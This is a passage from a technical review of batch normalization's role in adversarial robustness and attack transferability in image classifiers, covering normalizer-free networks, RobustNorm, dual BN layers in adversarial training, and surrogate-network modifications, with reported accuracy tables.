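| BN and fully connected | 72.4 |
| All three | 69.2 |

Masking the BN parameters alone works almost as well as the best combination. Su and colleagues suggest that attacks rely less on particular parameters in the convolutional layers, whose weights they think may be sparser. They also found that importance was more concentrated in the normalization layers than in the convolutional ones.

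But zeroing one BN scale replaces a whole channel with a constant, while zeroing one convolutional weight changes the channel only slightly, so the same masking rate disturbs the network much more when applied to BN. Randomly switching off channels in an unnormalized surrogate might help just as much. Su and colleagues also mask layer normalization in a vision transformer, where it works less well than masking the fully connected layers (58.6% versus 63.9%), so normalization parameters are not always the best to mask.

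This experiment shows that averaging over random versions of normalization layers can produce adversarial examples that work on many networks. An averaged attack on RNA would use a similar idea. The experiment does not test removing or replacing BN, because every masked ResNet50 was trained with BN and keeps most of its parameters.

### How to train a network with no normalization

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the variance doubles with every block. After the 16 blocks of a ResNet50, it would be $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as large as at the start. BN normally prevents this by keeping each block's contribution at a fixed size, so a network without BN needs another way to limit the variance.

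Fixup, which Hongyi Zhang, Yann Dauphin and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2019, replaces batch normalization mainly by changing the initial weights. It shrinks the weights inside each block, by more in deeper networks, and sets the last layer of each block to zero. As with SkipInit, each block's contribution then grows only during training.

The normalizer-free networks of Andrew Brock and colleagues control the weights throughout training. Before using a filter, the network replaces each of its $N$ weights $w$ with

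$$\hat{w}=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{w-m}{s}.$$

Here $m$ is the average of the filter's weights, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ is a fixed number. (Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper on adversarial training describes $N$ as the batch size, which appears to be a mistake.) The squares of the new weights always add up to $\gamma^2$, so a filter can't grow during training.

Subtracting the mean from a filter's weights solves a separate problem. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so the inputs to the next layer have a positive average. Suppose a filter has 576 weights with an average of 0.01, and its inputs average 0.4. If the weights and inputs are unrelated, the filter's output averages 576 × 0.01 × 0.4, or about 2.3. With a mean weight of zero, this shift disappears.

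Large updates can still destabilize training, so the later versions also use adaptive gradient clipping. If the gradient for a filter is longer than a set fraction of the length of the filter's weights, this method shortens it to that fraction. With a fraction of 0.01 and weights of length 1, it shortens a gradient of length 0.05 to 0.01. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* reports 86.5% ImageNet accuracy for the largest of these networks without extra training data, which was a record in 2021.

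Normalizer-free networks differ from a ResNet with its BN layers removed because they also fix the length of each filter. BN, by contrast, can multiply a channel by a large number if the channel's stored standard deviation is small. A normalizer-free network might therefore respond to attacks differently from either of the ResNets that Benz and colleagues compared.

### What removing normalization costs

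Benz and colleagues trained their unnormalized ResNets without such methods, using the same settings as for the versions with BN. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 76.54% to 71.60% for ResNet50 and from 70.50% to 66.51% for ResNet18. For VGG16, which was designed without BN, the difference was less than two points. With group normalization, ResNet50 reached 74.69% accuracy, recovering more than half of the loss, but it lost most of the robustness gained by removing BN.

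In adversarial training, a normalizer-free network can be more accurate than one with BN. Wang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, then attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent. AutoAttack here is a faster version that uses two of its four attacks, and the dash marks a combination they do not report.

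| Network | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet26 with BN | 52.65 | 10.55 | 3.78 |
| ResNet26 with instance normalization | 56.78 | 11.06 | – |
| ResNet26, normalizer-free | 70.13 | 12.24 | 5.04 |
| ResNet50 with BN | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
| ResNet50, normalizer-free | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to BN struggling to handle two kinds of images with one set of statistics. Instance normalization avoids that problem because it treats each image separately, but it gained only about a quarter as much ordinary accuracy as the normalizer-free ResNet26. So the mixture of images probably does not explain the whole improvement.

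Most of the gain is in ordinary accuracy. The normalizer-free ResNet50 outscored the version with BN by almost 15 points on ordinary images, nearly nine under PGD, and only about three under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks changed the normalizer-free ResNet26's predicted probabilities less than those of the version with BN. This is a third measure of smoothness, based on the network's outputs instead of its gradients.

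### Do normalizer-free networks make better surrogates?

No one appears to have directly tested how replacing batch normalization affects transferability. The closest evidence comes from Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022). *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* measured how well PGD attacks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, transferred between each pair of 69 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%. It treated high transfer as a sign of similarity and sorted the networks into ten clusters.

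A ResNet50 with group normalization clustered with the ordinary ResNets with BN. A normalizer-free ResNet50 was in a second cluster with three networks of a different design, and two other normalizer-free networks were in a third. This suggests that changing the kind of normalization affects a ResNet50's weaknesses less than removing normalization does. But the networks also differed in other ways, including activation function and input image size. Across all 69 networks, the basic type of architecture mattered most, and the design of the first layer mattered about as much as normalization.

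The similarity score can't rank surrogates, because Hwang and colleagues average the attack success rates in the two directions between each pair of networks. If examples from network A fool B 90% of the time and examples from B fool A 30% of the time, the pair gets the same score as one with 60% in both directions. Comparing how often examples from the normalizer-free ResNet50 and from the ordinary one fool the same targets would give a first indication of which is the better surrogate.

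## What happens when batch normalization's statistics are switched?

A trained network with batch normalization (BN) normally classifies images using its running statistics. When it uses the batch statistics of the attacked images instead, it classifies more of them correctly. Awais and colleagues conclude that poorly fitting running statistics cause BN's vulnerability. Their test may have measured something else, though, and later work on adversarial training attributes a larger role to the layer's learned scale and shift than to its statistics. There is little direct evidence on how the choice of statistics affects a surrogate.

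### How an attack could shift the activations

Running statistics describe the training images, which are normally clean. Awais and colleagues argue that an attack moves the activations away from those values, so the layer subtracts the wrong mean and divides by the wrong standard deviation. The same three researchers keep this explanation in the journal version, *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023).

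Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, one from each of four images, and the running statistics match them exactly, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24. An attack then adds 0.8 to the channel in every image, so the last value becomes 8.8. With running statistics, the layer's output for that value rises from 1.34 to (8.8 − 5) / 2.24, or about 1.70. The other three outputs rise by the same 0.36, and the next layer receives the whole shift. With batch statistics, the mean also rises by 0.8, to 5.8, which cancels the shift and leaves the output at (8.8 − 5.8) / 2.24, or 1.34.

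This correction works only if the attack moves most of the batch in the same direction. If the attacker changes only the last image, the batch mean rises to just 5.2 and the output is about 1.43, so most of the correction disappears. In a batch of 128 images, a single attacked image would hardly move the mean. The correction also fails if the attack adds 0.8 to two images and subtracts 0.8 from the other two, because the mean stays at 5.

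Awais and colleagues tested whether real attacks shift activations by passing PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images through a trained ResNet20 and comparing each channel's batch statistics with its running statistics. The two differed, and the channels that differed in one batch tended to differ in others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images with the Carlini-Wagner method and also found a shift in the mean and standard deviation of a network's features, averaged over 512 channels. Attacks therefore do shift the statistics, but it is harder to establish whether the shift causes the network's wrong answers.

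### Switching the statistics without retraining

Awais and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the statistics while keeping all the learned weights the same. They took trained networks, attacked the validation images, and classified them in batches of 128, once with running statistics and once with the statistics of the attacked batch. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (about five brightness steps), 0.008 on ImageNet (about two) and 0.2 on MNIST.

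The table gives accuracy in percent, first with running statistics and then with batch statistics.

| Images and network | Ordinary images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet20 | 99.2 / 99.1 | 7.7 / 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.1 / 87.2 | 23.1 / 46.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 93.61 / 89.09 | 29.07 / 55.05 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 91.66 / 89.31 | 63.61 / 73.44 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.56 / 91.36 | 53.68 / 57.58 |
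| CIFAR-100, ResNet20 | 68.9 / 58.7 | 7.3 / 18.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 62.7 / 63.5 | 4.4 / 19.0 |

Using batch statistics raised accuracy under PGD in every case, though it usually lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy under PGD doubled for the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 but rose by less than four points for VGG16. Awais and colleagues suggest that VGG16 gains less because its design predates BN, or because it has more parameters. But VGG16 gained about 16 points under FGSM and 14 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so its architecture can't be the whole reason for the small gain under PGD.

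Awais and colleagues also compared BN with networks that have no running statistics. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 29.0% for an unnormalized ResNet20, 30.1% with layer normalization and 39.0% with Fixup, compared with 23.8% for BN in this comparison. They present these results as support, since none of the three alternatives can suffer from outdated statistics. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, the Fixup network was less accurate than the one with BN (17.9% versus 23.7%).

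Judging by these figures, switching the statistics probably did more than correct a mismatch. If the mismatch were BN's main problem, correcting it should bring the network up to about the level of the unnormalized network, which never had running statistics. BN with batch statistics reached 46.6%, almost 18 points above that level. The unnormalized network's lower accuracy on ordinary images (82.9%) accounts for only part of the difference.

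### Did the attack use the same statistics as the classifier?

The switch may have disrupted the attack. PGD computes gradients through the network, and those gradients depend on the statistics in every BN layer. Awais and colleagues don't say which statistics the network used when they crafted the adversarial examples.

If the attack used running statistics, it targeted a slightly different network from the one that classified the images. The results with batch statistics would then measure transfer between two modes of one network, not robustness. An attacker who knew about the switch could compute the gradients through the batch statistics and might do much more damage.

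The evidence is mixed on whether the attacks used gradients computed with running statistics. The description of the experiment suggests they did, because it reads as if the images were attacked before the statistics were switched. However, momentum usually helps attacks transfer, and with batch statistics the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 was more accurate under the momentum attack (54.3%) than under PGD (46.6%). That would be unusual for a transfer attack between separate networks, but two modes with the same weights may not follow the usual pattern.

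Walter and colleagues' test of updating only the running statistics avoids this uncertainty. The new statistics came from attacked images, as the explanation requires, and they were fixed, so the attack could use them. With these statistics, the network had almost no robustness. The attack was larger, at 8/255, so the new statistics could still help modestly against smaller attacks.

Adversarial training exposes the running statistics to attacked images, so switching to batch statistics should help less afterward. The relative gains were smaller, as expected. On CIFAR-10, the switch raised accuracy under PGD by 101.7% after normal training but by only 30.5% after training on both clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 153.4% and 38.1%.

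But those gains are percentages of the accuracy before the switch, which adversarial training raises, so part of the reduction comes from dividing by a larger number. The CIFAR-10 ResNet20 gained 23.5 points from a base of 23.1%. If an adversarially trained network started at 45%, the same 23.5 points would be a gain of only 52%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the CIFAR-10 gain fell only from 71.7% to 57.3%.

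### RobustNorm

Batch statistics are impractical as a defence for single images. Awais and colleagues found that accuracy with BN fell to almost nothing when they calculated the statistics from very small batches. They therefore designed a replacement layer, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range instead of by the standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_B}{(u_B-l_B)^p}.$$

Here $u_B$ and $l_B$ are the largest and smallest activations in the batch. The paper uses $p = 0.2$ because training converged faster with that value, although some other values gave more robustness.

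For the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the range is 6, and $6^{0.2}$ is about 1.43. RobustNorm therefore turns 8 into 3 / 1.43, or about 2.10, where BN gives 1.34. The small power matters more when a channel's scale changes, because with $p = 0.2$ the layer normalizes scale only weakly. If the values are 100 times as large, BN's output stays the same, but RobustNorm's divisor grows only about 2.5 times, so its output grows about 40 times.

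A second version replaces the batch mean with the running mean, which helps with small batches. The table shows the accuracy under PGD, in percent, of networks trained with each layer.

| Images and network | BN | RobustNorm, batch mean | RobustNorm, running mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet38 | 20.80 | 72.28 | 72.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 26.29 | 67.53 | 72.07 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 62.79 | 78.24 | 76.95 |
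| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 51.52 | 79.28 | 75.81 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 4.4 | 20.5 | 18.7 |

On ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images was 62.9% with BN and 61.6% with RobustNorm, so the layer cost little there.

The last column counts against the explanation that led to RobustNorm. The running mean comes from clean images and passes a shift on to the next layer, as in the earlier example. But the version with the running mean does about as well as the one with the batch mean, and better for ResNet50, so correcting a shifted mean can't be the main source of the improvement.

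Weaker normalization may contribute. BN multiplies a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 by about 10, but RobustNorm multiplies it by only about 1.2 if the channel's range is 0.4. This would fit the finding that unnormalized networks are harder to attack. Awais and colleagues did not separate this effect from the others.

The gains may also be partly false. Under attack, a ResNet20 with RobustNorm kept about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the unnormalized one kept 29%. It would be surprising if changing the divisor gave a normally trained network that much real robustness. For ResNet38, RobustNorm's accuracy was 29.17% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 72.28% under PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation, so it may have made larger changes, but the gap could also mean that PGD missed many adversarial examples. The range depends only on the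 largest and smallest activations in a batch, which may make its gradient a poor guide for attacks. RobustNorm needs a test with AutoAttack, using gradients that pass through the same statistics the classifier uses.

### Separate layers for clean and adversarial images

The idea that attacked images need their own statistics also appears in work on adversarial training. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) trained 152-layer ResNets on ImageNet, using mixtures of clean images and adversarial versions of them. It then attacked the networks with 2,000 iterations of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. The attack targeted a random class, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under an untargeted attack of the same size.

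Training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images gave 20.9% accuracy under this attack. Xie and Yuille then kept the adversarial images and removed the clean ones a fifth at a time. With no clean images left, accuracy under attack was 39.2%. An existing method, which trains the network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version, had raised accuracy from 20.9% to only 23.0%.

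As the number of attack steps grew from 10 to 2,000, the accuracy of the networks trained on mixtures kept falling, while the accuracy of the network trained only on adversarial images levelled off. A short attack would therefore have made the networks trained on mixtures look more robust than they were.

To explain this, Xie and Yuille proposed the two-domain hypothesis, that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions. They cited earlier findings that adversarial images produce noisier activations and that a classifier can learn to tell them from clean ones. If a channel averages 4 on clean images and 6 on adversarial ones, for example, a BN layer that processes both together subtracts about 5, which leaves neither group centered at zero.

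Their remedy is to use two BN layers at each normalization position. During training, clean images pass through one and adversarial images through the other, and each layer has its own running statistics, scale and shift. The two branches share all other weights. At inference, images aren't labeled as clean or adversarial, so the network's operator must choose a branch.

With the adversarial branch, accuracy under attack was 38.3%, close to the 39.2% of the network trained only on adversarial images, and it levelled off as the attack grew longer. With the clean branch, accuracy on ordinary images was 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images. So the same filters can support either robustness to attack or accuracy on ordinary images, depending on which BN layers are used.

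The main practical drawback is having to choose which branch to use for each image. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) notes that getting the best of both branches would require an oracle that recognizes attacked images. Its method separates the BN layers only during training and uses the adversarial ones for every image at test time.

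Xie and Yuille also changed the training so that BN behaved as it does at inference. This raised accuracy under attack by another 1.6 to 3 points. The 3-point gain was for the network trained only on adversarial images, whose running statistics already came from attacked images. The difference between clean and adversarial images therefore doesn't explain all of the accuracy lost by using running statistics.

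### Statistics or scale and shift?

A second BN layer adds a separate set of statistics and a separate scale and shift. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested each on its own. They trained ResNet18 networks on equal parts clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, separating only the statistics in one setup and only the scale and shift in another.

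The table gives accuracy in percent. The first three results columns are for networks trained and attacked with a limit of 8/255, and the last is for 16/255.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Branch used | Ordinary images | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | – | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 | 0.48 |
| separate | separate | adversarial | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 | 23.14 |
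| separate | separate | clean | 94.91 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| shared | separate | adversarial | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 | 23.43 |
| shared | separate | clean | 94.74 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| separate | shared | adversarial | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 | 10.64 |
| separate | shared | clean | 89.22 | 49.48 | 42.95 | 0.00 |

A separate scale and shift provided almost the full benefit at both attack sizes, even though the statistics still came from the mixture that Xie and Yuille had blamed. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. The clean and adversarial branches in that setup used the same statistics, but one kept 44.63% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other almost none.

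Separate statistics alone also helped at 8/255, but for a reason that the two-domain hypothesis doesn't predict. After training, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was almost the same with statistics from clean images (42.95%) as with those from adversarial images (42.96%). If clean running statistics made a network vulnerable, accuracy should be much lower with them.

At a perturbation size of 16/255, however, a network with a shared scale and shift had 21.92% accuracy under PGD with the adversarial statistics and 1.08% with the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues stress the smaller benefit of separate statistics at this size, but the result also shows that using the wrong statistics can remove nearly all of a network's robustness. The choice of statistics therefore matters under some conditions, though less consistently than the choice of scale and shift.

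The first row of the table confirms the warning about weak attacks. With a single BN layer, the network kept 49.75% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, almost as much as with two layers, but only 7.03% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent robustness was false. Perhaps it had learned to recognize the kind of adversarial image it saw in training and treated those from other attacks as ordinary images.

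Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with the wrong statistics. A network trained only on adversarial images, but normalized with statistics from clean images, became about as robust as one trained with matching statistics. In another experiment, they swapped the statistics of the two branches at 16/255, so that adversarial images were normalized with clean statistics and clean images with adversarial statistics. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40%, compared with 22.51% without the swap. A network can apparently learn to be robust with either set of statistics, as long as its other weights adapt to it.

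They instead propose a two-task hypothesis, which holds that classifying ordinary images accurately and resisting attacks are different tasks, and that a network does better with some parameters reserved for each. In their account, these parameters need not be in BN, and separate final layers or small added modules can also work.

### How far apart are the two kinds of image?

Xie and Yuille supported the two-domain hypothesis by plotting the running statistics of 20 channels in each branch. The adversarial branch had larger means and variances. Zhang and colleagues point out that this comparison is flawed because the statistics in one layer depend on the scale and shift in the layers before it.

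For example, an earlier layer might multiply a channel by 1 in the clean branch and by 2 in the adversarial branch, with no shift in either. The same image then produces activations twice as large in the adversarial branch, and the next layer records a mean twice as high, solely because the branches scale the channel differently.

When Zhang and colleagues passed clean and adversarial images through the same branch, the two sets of statistics were close. They also found that random noise of the same size as an attack shifted the statistics by about as much. Such noise usually harms accuracy far less, so the size of the shift can't by itself explain why attacks succeed. This also counts against the explanation by Awais and colleagues, although an attack could still shift the statistics in a more harmful direction than noise does.

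In their 2022 work on adversarial training, Wang and colleagues offer similar evidence for two distributions, but their evidence has a more serious flaw. They trained one ResNet26 on clean ImageNet photographs and another on adversarial ones, then compared the running statistics of each channel in the 15th layer and found clear differences. But two separately trained networks learn different filters, so the seventh channel of one need not respond to the same pattern as the seventh channel of the other. The statistics could also differ between two networks trained on the same clean images, so the comparison is weak evidence of a difference between clean and adversarial images.

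### Removing batch normalization from mixed training

Wang and colleagues used the two-domain hypothesis to argue for removing BN altogether. Their normalizer-free ResNet50 beat the version with BN after mixed training, but that doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because the two networks also differ in how they control their weights.

Removing BN may also fail to solve the problem that separate BN layers solve. When the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack, both ResNet50s lost more than half of their apparent robustness. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues at 8/255, the adversarial branch of a network with separate BN layers lost only about a tenth of its apparent robustness. The comparison is rough because the images, architectures and versions of AutoAttack differ, but it fits the two-task hypothesis, since removing BN leaves the network with one set of parameters for both tasks.

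A direct test would train four networks on the same mixture of images: one with a single BN layer, one with two BN layers, one with no normalization, and one with no normalization but a separate scale and shift for each kind of image. If the fourth network did much better than the third under AutoAttack, the separate scale and shift would be responsible, because neither network uses batch statistics.

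### What switching statistics might do to a surrogate

All these results concern the network under attack. An attacker could also switch the statistics of a surrogate, by crafting adversarial examples with batch statistics or by recalculating the running statistics on new images. Benz and colleagues came closest to testing this in their transfer tests, but they removed BN or trained the surrogate adversarially rather than varying the statistics of a given surrogate. Galloway and colleagues did not vary them either in their smaller VGG test.

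If the adversarial examples in the switching test by Awais and colleagues came from gradients with running statistics, the test also measures transfer. The surrogate is the network with running statistics, and the target is the same network with batch statistics. On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the ResNet20's accuracy by 69 points with running statistics and 41 with batch statistics, so roughly 60% of the drop carried over. The share was about 76% for the ResNet18 on ImageNet and 85% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. These results would show how much an attack can depend on the exact statistics, but not which statistics produce examples that fool other networks, because the surrogate and target share every weight.

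Mathematically, there is little reason to expect batch statistics in themselves to have a large effect. The gradient loses the part that would shift or rescale a whole group of activations, as it does in layers that compute their statistics from a single image, but the groups here are much larger. With 32 images and a 56 by 56 grid, a gradient in a random direction loses on average only about 0.002% of its squared length. An attack gradient isn't random, so it could lose more, particularly if attacks tend to shift the same channels in every image. Switching also changes the values of the statistics, which could alter the gradient in other ways.

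Batch statistics would also cause practical problems for an attacker with only one image. BN works poorly with the statistics of very small batches, so the attacker would have to add other images to the batch, and the perturbation would then depend on which images they added. Recalculated running statistics avoid this dependence because they stay fixed during the attack.

### Other changes to the surrogate

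A method with a similar name does something different. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, train a generator to craft perturbations that fool classifiers of other kinds of images, such as birds or cars, using only ImageNet photographs and an ImageNet surrogate. One problem is that image collections differ in brightness and contrast. The standard deviation of ImageNet's pixel values, for instance, is about twice that of SVHN's. Their random normalization module imitates such differences by changing the image before it enters the surrogate:

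$$RN(x)=\sigma\cdot\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}+\mu.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are ImageNet's usual pixel mean and standard deviation, and the module randomly draws $\mu'$ around 0.50 and $\sigma'$ around 0.75. The surrogate's standard preprocessing then subtracts $\mu$ and divides by $\sigma$, which leaves $(x-\mu')/\sigma'$, an image normalized with the wrong constants. Since $\sigma$ is about 0.23, a typical draw reduces the contrast to less than a third of its usual level.

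The module doesn't alter any BN layer. If the surrogate has BN, the changed images may no longer match its running statistics, but the experiment was not designed to measure this. Gains from random normalization are therefore evidence about the effect of varying the inputs, not of switching BN statistics.

Some recent attacks do change the surrogate. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) adapts the surrogate's weights while searching for a good starting perturbation. At each step, the attack changes the image to raise the loss and the surrogate's weights to lower it, as in a brief round of adversarial training. It restores the original weights for each new batch.

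With a ResNet50 surrogate and ten ImageNet targets, an attack that combines momentum and input diversity succeeded 39.5% of the time on average. Starting from the learned perturbation raised this to 46.5%, and continuing to adapt the weights during the final attack raised it to 49.3%. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the surrogate's BN statistics. The running statistics would have changed along with the weights if the surrogate ran in training mode, but stayed fixed if it ran in inference mode, so the improvement can't be attributed to either changing or fixed statistics.

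A network with separate BN layers for clean and adversarial inputs would make a cleaner test, because its two branches share every filter. An attacker could craft a set of adversarial examples through each branch and try both sets on the same targets. In the tests by Benz and colleagues, I-FGSM examples from adversarially trained surrogates with BN transferred much better than those from ordinary surrogates, so examples from the adversarial branch should transfer better to convolutional targets. The setups of Zhang and colleagues, in which the branches share either their statistics or their scale and shift, could then isolate the effect of the part that still differs.
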